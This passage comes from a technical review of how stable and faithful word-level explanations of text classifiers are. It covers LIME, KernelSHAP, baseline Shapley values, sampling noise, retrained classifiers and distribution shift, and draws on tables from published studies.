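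| Dataset | LIME | Partition SHAP | Free paraphrase | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.439 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.598 |

I would not read this as a gain in faithfulness, because agreement with people measures plausibility. Some of the agreement could come from the language model instead of the classifier. The language model already encodes which words carry sentiment, it was instructed to aim for a particular label, and the procedure favored masking words that already had high scores. Broken text also doesn't fully explain LIME's results, since Partition SHAP removes words too and stays above chance on all three datasets. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) defends simple masking, reporting that replacement by a language model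 made Anchors, a related explanation method, ten times slower without a significant advantage, and that the resulting sentences were often still meaningless.

### Whether axioms settle the choice of baseline

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, defend Shapley values for financial language. They use *baseline Shapley values*, in which a fixed text, the baseline *x′*, supplies whatever is missing:

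$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{F \setminus S})$$

This baseline is unrelated to the random baseline for faithfulness scores. One of their examples reports "strong" earnings "for this quarter", and the baseline they wrote for it is "The company reported financial statement for this year." FinBERT, a BERT classifier for financial text, scores the example at 0.94 and the baseline at −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. If "stable" replaces "strong", it receives 0.57. Because a person chose the replacements, texts that mix the example and the baseline stay close to ordinary English, which is an advantage over random deletion.

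Chen and Guo base their case for trusting the scores on axioms. Under one axiom, a phrase must not receive a negative score if substituting it for its baseline phrase never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text. Under another, a phrase that always produces a higher output than an alternative must score at least as high. They prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy these axioms and several more, and argue that a method that behaves properly where we know what to expect deserves more confidence in other cases.

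The proofs all assume that someone has already chosen a baseline, as does the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values. The version of the theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) takes as given a *simplification function*, which turns a list of present and absent words into an actual input. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier objected that the many versions of the Shapley value give such different results that the uniqueness theorem no longer serves its purpose. The one they recommend, which Chen and Guo adopt, still requires the user to choose a baseline.

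In the "not bad" example, suppose both scores for "bad" now come from a single classifier, which gives 0.1 when the software deletes "not" and 0.5 when it replaces "not" with a neutral filler. The other three scores are the same either way. The Shapley values for "not" and "bad" are then 0.3 and 0 with deletion, and 0.1 and 0.2 with the filler. Both pairs add up to 0.3 and satisfy all the standard Shapley axioms, but they rank the words in opposite order. Chen and Guo's first axiom allows both pairs. Under deletion, adding "bad" lowers the score in one context and raises it in the other, so the axiom doesn't restrict the value for "bad". With the filler, adding "bad" never lowers the score, so the axiom requires a value of at least 0, which 0.2 satisfies.

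Reliable explanations in easy cases also don't establish that explanations will be reliable in hard ones. The axioms constrain a word's score when the word shifts the classifier's output in the same direction in every context. Negation, irony and technical phrases are hard because they change that direction, and in these cases the baseline determines the score.

Chen and Guo do not settle on one baseline in their own examples. They replace "earnings" with "financial statement" in one sentence and with "item" in another. In a larger experiment, they had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and they attributed the ratings to whole sections instead of words. Removing a section leaves a readable document, so this design largely avoids fragments. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, with an empty text as the baseline, the rating was 10.0, of which credit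 risks received 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. For another company, they used the previous year's report as the baseline. They call both baselines valid, the empty text for absolute attribution and the previous year's report for relative attribution. A serious risk described in the same words in both years could receive a high score against the empty text but must receive zero against the previous year's report, and both results would satisfy every axiom.

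## How sampling and retraining change explanations of the same text

An explanation can also change when the document, the baseline and every other setting stay the same. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, groups variation from random sampling, repeated runs, small edits and changes to the classifier as the "stability issue". These causes need different remedies. Drawing more artificial texts reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove a difference between two trained classifiers, or the randomness of a language model that answers the same prompt differently each time.

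### Sampling noise in LIME

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how much LIME's explanations depend on the number of artificial texts. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on three datasets, generated explanations using between 1,000 and 7,000 artificial texts, and compared each with the explanation from the default 5,000.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
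|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom to diagnosis | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

These figures don't measure the similarity of two default runs. An explanation from 1,000 texts is noisier than a default one, and the reference explanation also depends on random sampling. Burger and colleagues don't name the similarity measure they used to calculate the percentages. They used TextExplainer, the LIME implementation in the ELI5 library, with its default surrogate model, so the LIME package might give different figures.

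Burger and colleagues' repeated runs on unchanged texts, a baseline for their rewording algorithm XAIFooler, are easier to interpret. With 4,500 artificial texts per film review, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, so on average almost one of the five dropped out. With 1,500 artificial texts per gender-bias text, 87% to 93% of the top two words stayed in the top two. Burger and colleagues argue that an earlier study of rewordings greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it drew only 500 artificial texts.

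Longer documents need more artificial texts because their individual word scores tend to be smaller. Suppose that all artificial texts count equally, and that the surrogate model's errors have a standard deviation of *σ* and are unrelated to which words remain. With *n* artificial texts, LIME's way of choosing deletions then gives each word's score a standard error of about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}$$

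almost regardless of the document's length. For *σ* = 0.2 and *n* = 5,000, this is about 0.007. If the words together account for a difference of 0.9 in the predicted probability, the average score is 0.09 in a text with ten distinct words, but only 0.006 in a review with 140, which is about the size of the noise. A few strong words still stand out in the review, while the words below them change places from run to run. Halving the noise takes four times as many artificial texts. LIME's default weights change these figures but not the square-root rule.

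The sample size required by Mardaoui and Garreau's convergence theorem contains the factor exp(10/*ν*²), which is about 10<sup>69</sup> at the default width. This is too large to be a practical guide, so users have to find how many texts to sample by trial and error.

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, did this for cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, which they classified with a convolutional network. With 5,000 artificial texts, LIME's explanations of the same report changed between runs. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged 50,000 texts to be close to the minimum for repeatable explanations. By the square-root rule, this tenfold increase reduces the noise by a factor of about three. It also raised the computing time from a few seconds to a few minutes per report, so they switched to a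 gradient method that took one or two seconds.

### Sampling noise in KernelSHAP

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran KernelSHAP on BERT classifiers with five random seeds. They used 500 customer reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, in which the first sentence may imply or contradict the second. The rank correlation in the table is Spearman's, which is 1 if two runs rank all tokens in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

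| Artificial texts | Top-5 tokens shared, Yelp | Rank correlation, Yelp | Top-5 tokens shared, MNLI | Rank correlation, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 1.79 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 3.19 | 0.52 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 3.73 | 0.63 | 4.08 | 0.76 | 123 |

With 25 artificial texts, the default in the Captum library, the top five tokens for a Yelp review usually share at most one with the top five from the next run. Even with 8,000 artificial texts, more than one of the five still depends on chance. The mean squared difference between two sets of scores does not reveal this instability. On Yelp, it was 0.00 with 25 artificial texts, the setting in which the rankings differed most.

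Stability fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to phrases, because a single word or short phrase can decide the label and the number of possible word combinations grows much faster than the text. A limited sample therefore covers a smaller share of the combinations in a longer text. Ten words form 45 pairs, whereas 140 words form 9,730, more than the largest sample in the table.

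Their remedy is a second BERT model that learns to predict Shapley values from texts they have already explained. About 5,000 such texts are enough for high accuracy, and the model then returns the same scores for a given text every time, in under 50 milliseconds. Those scores can still be wrong, because the model repeats its prediction errors too. Similarly, *Green LIME* (2025) points out that fixing LIME's random seed stops its results from differing between runs but repeats the same sampling error each time.

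### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

KernelSHAP needs fewer artificial texts when it has fewer units to score. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) removed whole sentences instead of single tokens. They explained each text ten times and compared the top quarter of units across runs by Jaccard similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the median gain in similarity over token-level explanations for four classifiers.

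| Dataset | Words per text | Sentences per text | Gain from removing whole sentences | Gain from adding up token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 232 | 10 | 62 to 67 | −5 to 0 |
| Medical abstracts | 184 | 8 | 25 to 65 | −2 to 13 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2,603 | 117 | 12 to 36 | −17 to 8 |

The number of possible subsets explains most of this pattern. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, and KernelSHAP drew about 2,070 artificial texts for it, enough to cover most of the subsets that matter. A 117-sentence review has about 10<sup>35</sup> subsets, so more sampling noise remains. Adding up the token scores within each sentence also produces sentence scores, but these keep the tokens' noise.

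Sentence scores are much less precise than token scores about which text the classifier relied on. To change the predicted label, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 50% to 65% of the text in order of sentence scores, but only 15% to 39% in order of token scores. Part of this gap is unavoidable because removing a sentence also removes its irrelevant words. A high score for a sentence that contains "not bad" also can't show whether the classifier relied on "not", on "bad" or on the combination.

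It is also uncertain whether highlighting helps readers. Crowd workers labelled 87% of film reviews correctly without any highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. When they judged whether Wikipedia articles were promotional, they were correct 62%, 65% and 61% of the time, respectively. The difference between sentence and token highlighting was not statistically significant in either task after correction for multiple comparisons.

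### Explanations of retrained classifiers

Retraining changes the classifier itself, even when the data and training procedure stay the same. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting parameters of the layers on top of the pretrained network. The two classifiers in a pair therefore had more in common than two networks trained from scratch. The study used four pretrained networks (BERT, RoBERTa and a compressed version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews, and short biographies labelled by profession. Paired classifiers gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of test documents, and Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only where the labels matched.

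In a second test, they compared each trained classifier with an untrained one that had the pretrained network but random parameters in the top layers. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top quarter of tokens, averaged over all 16 combinations of network and dataset. They did not test LIME.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
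| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
| Simple gradients | 68 | 69 |

A similarity of 65 means that the two lists share roughly 79% of their tokens; random lists would score about 14. Of the four methods, only KernelSHAP produced explanations that clearly depended on training. With simple gradients, a trained classifier's explanation was as similar to an untrained network's as to that of a retrained version. The one exception for KernelSHAP was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the similarity was 85 with the untrained classifier and 50 with the retrained one.

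Sampling noise probably affects the KernelSHAP figures. Zafar and colleagues drew 2,048 artificial texts plus two per token, and Yang and colleagues found large differences between runs on a single classifier with about that many. In *More Than Words*, scoring sentences instead of tokens raised the similarity between two runs on the same BERT classifier by a median of 62 points on film reviews. Since similarity can't exceed 100, the token-level runs must have scored 38 or less for at least half the reviews. Yet two separately trained BERT classifiers averaged 68 on the same dataset, with the same formula for the number of artificial texts.

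Explanations of two different classifiers should not agree better than two explanations of one classifier. They may have done so because the retraining test used the same random seed, and therefore the same artificial texts, for both classifiers. Shared sampling errors would then have made the explanations more alike than they would have been with separate samples. To separate the effects of retraining and sampling, researchers would need to explain each classifier several times with fresh artificial texts and compare the variation within classifiers with the variation between them.

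Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that explanations of untrained classifiers were more faithful than the random baseline. With BERT on film-review sentences, the untrained classifier's label changed after an average of 26% of tokens were masked in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. But an untrained network's output still depends more on some tokens than on others, and a faithful explanation should identify those tokens. A better reading of the result is that a good faithfulness score is not evidence that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

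### Whether a changed explanation is wrong

The retraining test is based on *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs receive identical explanations. Exact Shapley values always meet this requirement because they depend only on the outputs. However, the paired classifiers usually agreed on the labels of real documents, but they could still have assigned different probabilities and responded very differently to artificial texts.

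Suppose one classifier gives the review "superb and moving" a positive score of 0.9 because it contains "superb", and would give it 0.5 without that word. A second classifier also gives it 0.9, but relies on "moving" in the same way. A correct explanation of the first classifier assigns 0.4 to "superb" and nothing to "moving", and a correct explanation of the second does the reverse. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy between words as one cause of their results, since a favourable review usually contains several words of praise.

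LIME's scores are linear in the classifier's outputs, so without sampling noise, the difference between two classifiers' explanations is the explanation of the difference between the classifiers. If the explanations still differ after heavy sampling, the classifiers' outputs really do differ, although perhaps only in odd responses to unnatural fragments. This matters to someone who receives an explanation of a decision, because the explanation can be right about the version of the classifier in use while another version, trained on the same data and equally accurate, would have given the same decision for different reasons.

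Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, ask whether such shifts come from the model or from the explanation method. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning. To exclude changes due to corrected errors, they kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. When LayerCAM produced the heatmaps, the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlapped most for InceptionV3 (0.777), followed by DenseNet201 (0.699). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first (0.690) and InceptionV3 second (0.643). ResNet50V2 came last with both methods.

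Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers who claim an explanation is stable must either name the explanation method or show that the claim holds across several. Because fine-tuning changed the networks, their experiment doesn't establish how much of each shift in the heatmaps reflected a real change in the network. The overlap measure also gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover a large part of the image.

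They tested no text, but the retraining results of Zafar and colleagues contain similar reversals. On financial headlines, BERT's explanations were more stable than RoBERTa's with simple gradients (65 against 52) but less stable with SmoothGrad (53 against 66). On film-review sentences, BERT's were more stable with integrated gradients (53 against 37) but slightly less stable with KernelSHAP (63 against 65). It therefore makes little sense to call a text classifier's explanations stable without naming the method. Elangovan and Ting recommend testing at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. LIME and KernelSHAP would be a weak pair, since both fit a linear surrogate model to copies of the text with words missing.

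### Language models with random outputs

The classifiers discussed so far always return the same probabilities for the same text. A large language model that classifies a text by generating an answer usually samples its words, so repeating the request may produce a different answer. The value *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula is then random.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which Shapley guarantees hold when a model can give different outputs for the same text. Local accuracy, which they call efficiency, is no longer guaranteed. Its proof adds up all the scores, and the value of every partial text cancels because it appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign. If the software queries the model again each time it needs a value, the values for the same partial text can differ and no longer cancel.

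In the "not bad" example, suppose the fragment "not" scores 0.4 when the software computes the Shapley value for "not", but 0.5 when it computes the Shapley value for "bad". The values are then 0.3 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". They add up to 0.25, although the scores for the full and empty texts differ by 0.3.

Two other guarantees hold only conditionally. *Symmetry* gives two features equal scores if adding either one has the same effect in every context, and the *null player* property gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output. Naudot and colleagues prove that each property holds if its condition is true of the values actually drawn. This is a weak assurance because even an irrelevant word will rarely leave every random answer unchanged, so it will usually receive a small score by chance.

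All three guarantees hold again if the software stores the first answer for each partial text and reuses it. This also reduces the number of requests for *n* features from about *n* · 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. In the example, storing 0.4 for "not" gives Shapley values of 0.3 and 0, and storing 0.5 gives 0.35 and −0.05. Both pairs add up to 0.3, so scores that satisfy every axiom can still change when someone reruns the explanation without the stored answers.

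Naudot and colleagues also tried versions that need less computation. Removing each feature once from the full text violates local accuracy. Computing Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features violates both local accuracy and symmetry.

They illustrated the methods by giving GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. Each feature was a whole symptom, and the value of each partial list was the similarity between its answer and the answer to the full list. Across lists of different lengths, the version with stored answers stayed closest to the version with fresh draws. However, the version with fresh draws is itself random, and the experiment measured similarity between answers rather than the probability of a label. It therefore does not show how much word scores vary when a language model classifies text.

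If the software can read the label probabilities directly, it can avoid most of this randomness. Otherwise it can average several answers for each partial text to bring the scores closer to the Shapley values of the average output. With fresh draws the scores still won't add up exactly, but the gap shrinks with more answers. The number of requests grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so averaging 20 answers for each takes more than 20,000 requests to explain one prediction.

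## What happens to explanations in new domains and at later dates

A classifier in use usually stays the same while unfamiliar documents reach it, whereas retraining changes the classifier and leaves the documents the same. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned from film reviews that "unpredictable" is praise, and it now receives the car review "The steering is unpredictable." It will probably call the sentence positive. If LIME then gives "unpredictable" a high positive score, the explanation is faithful because the word did drive the prediction, even though the prediction is wrong. A driver who reads the explanation will notice the mistake, but a program that checks only whether explanations are faithful will miss it.

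Research on distribution shift has to separate three questions: whether the explanation changes, whether it stays faithful to the classifier, and whether it can help detect that the classifier is failing. Few studies address more than one of these questions, and even fewer test LIME or KernelSHAP on text.

### Whether the highlighted words change

Under a shift, the highlighted words change because different documents arrive, or because someone trains the classifier on different data.

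Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on each of six sets of reviews, in two groups of three. One group contains SST (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp (mostly restaurant reviews), and the other contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. They ran each classifier on its own test set and on the other two in its group. They used five attribution methods, which were attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), the input multiplied by its gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

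For a pantry review that praises a product as delicious and well priced, scaled attention gives the most weight to "delicious" in the classifier trained on pantry reviews. In the two classifiers trained on music products, it highlights "good" and "would recommend". For a Yelp review of a pastry, it highlights "must taste" in the Yelp classifier and "amazing" in the two film classifiers. These differences make sense, since each classifier relies on words that were common in its training data.

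Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the full word rankings of in-domain and out-of-domain classifiers on the same texts. Integrated gradients and input times gradient produced similar rankings whichever domain the classifier came from, while DeepLIFT's rankings had little or no correlation. Attention weights fell in between, with correlations of 0.68 between the SST and IMDB classifiers and 0.58 between the SST and Yelp classifiers. Zafar and colleagues' test with untrained classifiers showed that a method can look stable because it barely responds to what the classifier has learned, so the high correlations should not be read as a sign of quality.

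New documents also change which words explanations rank highest. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, collected the words that scaled attention selected from fact-checking stories. Frequent words included "web", "site" and "published" in stories from before May 2019, and "video", "social" and "post" in stories from after May 2020. The classifier was the same in both periods, so the change reflects how misinformation spread. It does not show whether the explanations got better or worse.

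Two studies of other data types found similar changes with SHAP. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained non-neural detectors of AI-written text on 30 measurements per document, such as word count and readability. The most influential measurements differed markedly between a corpus containing a lot of fiction and one drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. In *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for detecting Android malware, the 100 features KernelSHAP ranked highest fluctuated from month to month. That comparison used 100 test samples a month, so some of the fluctuation could be due to which samples were drawn.

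### Why faithfulness scores need a random baseline

Many sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores rose outside the training domain, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected explanations to become less faithful there. The rise is misleading, as the results for their Yelp classifier show. The table uses the normalised scores, for which higher is better. Each ratio is the score for scaled attention divided by the score for random word rankings.

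| Test data | F1 score | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Ratio | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.89 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

When the Yelp classifier is applied to SST, scaled attention identifies sufficient words only slightly better than chance. Its sufficiency score rises from 0.32 to 0.45, but the score for randomly chosen words rises more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the ratio of the two falls from 1.39 to 1.10. On IMDB, the raw score hardly changes, at 0.34, but the random score drops to 0.18 and the ratio rises to 1.89. The raw scores alone would wrongly suggest that scaled attention works better on SST than on IMDB.

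The normalisation offers one reason why random scores can move so much. If the classifier's confidence in the kept words lies between its confidence in a blank input and in the full text, normalised sufficiency simplifies to

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{p(r)-p(0)}{p(x)-p(0)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.95, a blank input 0.50 and a random selection of words from the review 0.60. The selection's score is its gain over the blank input divided by the full text's gain, or 0.10/0.45 = 0.22. In a new domain, the classifier gives the full text only 0.75. If the random words still get 0.60, their score is now 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. The score rises only because the classifier is less confident in the full text.

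Text length may also contribute, since SST sentences average 17 tokens and Yelp reviews more than 150. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the IMDB classifier's random baseline moves in the opposite direction, from 0.32 on long IMDB reviews to 0.24 on short SST sentences.

Normalised sufficiency cannot exceed 1, so its ratio to the random score can reach at most 2.4 when the random score is 0.41, compared with 4.3 when it is 0.23. Dividing the gain over random by the largest possible gain corrects for this difference. By that measure, scaled attention still declines, from 12% of the possible gain on Yelp to 7% on SST.

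The comparison so far changes the documents along with the domain. A clearer comparison uses the same test set for classifiers trained on different data. Each figure below is the sufficiency of scaled attention divided by the random baseline.

| Test data | Trained on SST | Trained on IMDB | Trained on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | **1.34** | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| IMDB | 1.71 | **1.72** | 1.89 |
| Yelp | 1.75 | 1.37 | **1.39** |

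None of the in-domain figures (in bold) is the highest in its row, as each would be if explanations became less faithful outside the training domain. At least for scaled attention, these data therefore show no general loss of faithfulness, even after correcting for the baseline.

Scaled attention was also the only method that beat random rankings on both measures in all 18 combinations of training and test data. DeepLIFT fell below the random baseline for comprehensiveness in five of the twelve out-of-domain combinations, all among the Amazon datasets. But it also fell below the baseline in-domain for pantry goods and digital music, so a user who compared it with random rankings before deployment would have seen the problem.

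### LIME and GradientSHAP on later data

Zhao and colleagues asked the same question about texts from later dates. They fine-tuned BERT on texts from an early period, then explained its predictions for held-out texts from that period and from two later ones. The six tasks were news topics (AGNews), two fact-checking collections (X-FACT and FactCheck), Amazon reviews of digital music and of pantry goods, and Yelp ratings. They tested the five methods from the earlier study, plus LIME, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, but not KernelSHAP.

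Some researchers call all change over time "concept drift", but *Drift Happens* (2026) reserves that term for concept shift. Splitting data by date mixes concept shift with covariate and label shift.

Each cell below gives the ratio to the random baseline for the training period, the next period and the latest period. A ratio of 1.00 means no better than random.

| Task | LIME, sufficiency | LIME, comprehensiveness | GradientSHAP, sufficiency | GradientSHAP, comprehensiveness |
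|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.98, 1.06, 1.02 | 1.22, 1.43, 1.38 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 1.03, 1.01, 1.02 |
| X-FACT | 1.03, 1.03, 1.03 | 1.05, 1.06, 1.01 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.96, 1.00, 0.92 |
| FactCheck | 1.06, 1.04, 1.24 | 0.96, 1.03, 1.00 | 1.03, 0.88, 0.96 | 1.08, 1.01, 0.98 |
| Amazon digital music | 0.55, 0.57, 0.58 | 1.08, 1.09, 1.05 | 0.77, 0.81, 0.82 | 1.19, 1.19, 1.18 |
| Amazon pantry | 0.57, 0.59, 0.56 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.73 | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.85, 0.87, 0.86 |
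| Yelp | 0.95, 0.85, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 |

On later data, LIME scored below the random baseline for sufficiency on Yelp reviews and both kinds of Amazon review (digital music and pantry goods), and for comprehensiveness on Yelp and pantry goods. GradientSHAP did not exceed the baseline for sufficiency in any task, and clearly exceeded it for comprehensiveness only on digital music.

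The passage of time did not cause most of these poor results. LIME's sufficiency on digital music was 0.55 before any shift and 0.58 in the latest period. Yelp was the only dataset on which LIME got noticeably worse on both measures, and on AGNews its comprehensiveness improved.

Sampling noise can't fully account for the low figures either. If LIME had drawn far too few artificial texts, its rankings would have been close to random and the ratios close to 1. A ratio of 0.55 means that LIME systematically chose words that preserved the prediction less well than random words. On digital music, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and input times gradient also fell below the random baseline for sufficiency, although all three were above it for comprehensiveness. Removing the words they chose affected the prediction, but those words did not support the label on their own. One reason may be that the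 data are imbalanced. About 94% of the digital music reviews in the version that Chrysostomou and Aletras used were positive, so the classifier may label almost any handful of words positive.

The results also conflict with those of DeYoung and colleagues, who found that LIME clearly beat random scores on film reviews with no shift. The two studies used different datasets, classifiers and versions of the measures, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many artificial texts LIME generated. Their figures are a good reason to check LIME against a random baseline on the task at hand, but weaker evidence that LIME generally does worse than chance.

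Zhao and colleagues expected faithfulness to fall whenever accuracy fell, because a less accurate classifier should also be less confident. On two of their tasks, the two did not fall together. On digital music, the classifier's F1 score fell from 69.3 to 58.2, the largest loss in the study, yet LIME's ratios hardly changed and the comprehensiveness ratio of scaled attention fell only from 2.71 to 2.52. On FactCheck, the F1 score was 71.1 in the training period and 73.5 in the latest one, but the comprehensiveness ratio of scaled attention was 2.85 in the training period, 0.99 in the next and 1.06 in the latest. The FactCheck figures contradict the paper's claim that scaled attention beat the random baseline by a large margin in all settings.

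Monitoring would have had to include faithfulness to detect the change on FactCheck and accuracy to detect the failing music classifier.

The shift was mild in three of the six tasks (X-FACT, pantry goods and Yelp), where the F1 score changed by less than two points over time. A test with a larger shift would be useful, but a search of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured the faithfulness of LIME or KernelSHAP on shifted text. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) compares LIME explanations across three audio datasets. The 2022 experiments with BERT remain the most direct evidence for LIME on text.

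### Doubts about sufficiency

Even with a random baseline, sufficiency may not measure what it is meant to. Zhao and colleagues came to this view after using a second test, FRESH, which trains a new BERT classifier on only the top 20% of tokens in each text, as selected by an attribution method. If those tokens contain enough information for the prediction, the new classifier should do nearly as well as one trained on the full texts.

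On AGNews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was below the random baseline in every period, while that of input times gradient was well above it. With FRESH, however, DeepLIFT did better than input times gradient. The classifier that used the words chosen by DeepLIFT reached an F1 score of 86.7 in the training period and 81.6 in the latest period, compared with 81.5 and 73.7 for the one that used the words chosen by input times gradient.

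Zhao and colleagues then compared the new classifier's predictions with the original classifier's instead of with the correct labels. The two classifiers agreed on about 80% of later Yelp reviews with DeepLIFT's words and 55% with those from input times gradient. The researchers conclude that sufficiency cannot be trusted on later data and is doubtful even without a shift.

The conflict is real, but it doesn't prove that FRESH is right. Sufficiency measures how the original classifier responds to a fragment, although that classifier was never trained on fragments. FRESH measures how well a second classifier can learn to predict labels from fragments, and it may use clues that the first did not. If an attribution method selected "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one, the second classifier could learn to predict the label perfectly, even if neither word had influenced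 the original predictions.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also found little connection between the two kinds of test. For each of their 18 combinations of training and test data, they correlated the five attribution methods' FRESH scores with their sufficiency scores. The correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97. Each is based on only five methods, so most are too uncertain to interpret on their own. Still, a team that chose its explanation method by sufficiency alone could easily have chosen a different one using FRESH.

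### Select-then-predict models

FRESH can also be used to build a classifier whose explanations need less testing. In a *select-then-predict model*, one component selects some of the words and a second predicts the label from those words only. Words that the first component leaves out cannot affect the second, so researchers call such models inherently faithful. This guarantee covers only the second component. The first still reads the whole text, and nothing explains why it chose those words.

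HardKuma and SPECTRA train both components together, using an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. The table shows F1 scores from Zhao and colleagues for the training period and the latest period. In these results, FRESH selects words by scaled attention.

| Task | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 84.4 → 79.4 | 81.9 → 77.4 | 89.1 → 85.5 | 87.0 → 83.3 |
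| X-FACT | 34.3 → 30.0 | 9.9 → 12.5 | 38.2 → 38.2 | 32.5 → 30.0 |
| FactCheck | 55.6 → 49.8 | 47.3 → 41.9 | 71.1 → 73.5 | 71.8 → 74.2 |
| Amazon digital music | 66.4 → 54.4 | 65.8 → 52.1 | 69.3 → 58.2 | 63.6 → 50.2 |
| Amazon pantry | 67.4 → 67.0 | 63.5 → 62.7 | 69.6 → 68.1 | 62.2 → 57.8 |
| Yelp | 39.1 → 43.2 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 60.3 → 61.0 | 56.5 → 58.5 |

Most of these models held up on later data about as well as their full-text counterparts. Where they did much worse, as HardKuma did on X-FACT and Yelp, they had already done much worse on data from the training period. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using HardKuma and SPECTRA on later data only if they match the full-text model on that earlier data. These models are robust only in the sense that selecting words adds little to the loss in performance. On digital music, HardKuma still lost almost 14 points and FRESH more than 13.

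Chrysostomou and Aletras found no significant difference between HardKuma and the full-text LSTM in nine of twelve combinations in new domains. FRESH matched full-text BERT in five of twelve when it used scaled attention or DeepLIFT. The figure for HardKuma is generous, because a large difference can be non-significant when a model's results vary widely between runs. The version trained on SST averaged 65.7 on IMDB, more than six points below the LSTM, but the difference was not significant because its five runs had a standard deviation of 15.1.

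HardKuma's selection behavior also carried over to new domains. It had learned to select about 11 tokens from Yelp reviews, and it selected roughly as many from the much longer IMDB reviews. On SST sentences, the Yelp version selected 14% of the text, while the version trained on SST selected 57%. The Yelp version's F1 score was well below the full-text LSTM's on both datasets, with 72.4 against 80.4 on SST and 73.3 against 84.5 on IMDB.

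A select-then-predict model has to be chosen before training. It offers nothing to someone who must explain the predictions of an existing classifier.

### Reusing old explanations on new data

LIME and SHAP normally compute a new explanation for each document. An auditor may prefer to summarise a classifier's behaviour once and rely on that summary. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) studied how well such summaries still describe a classifier after the data distribution shifts, using tabular data.

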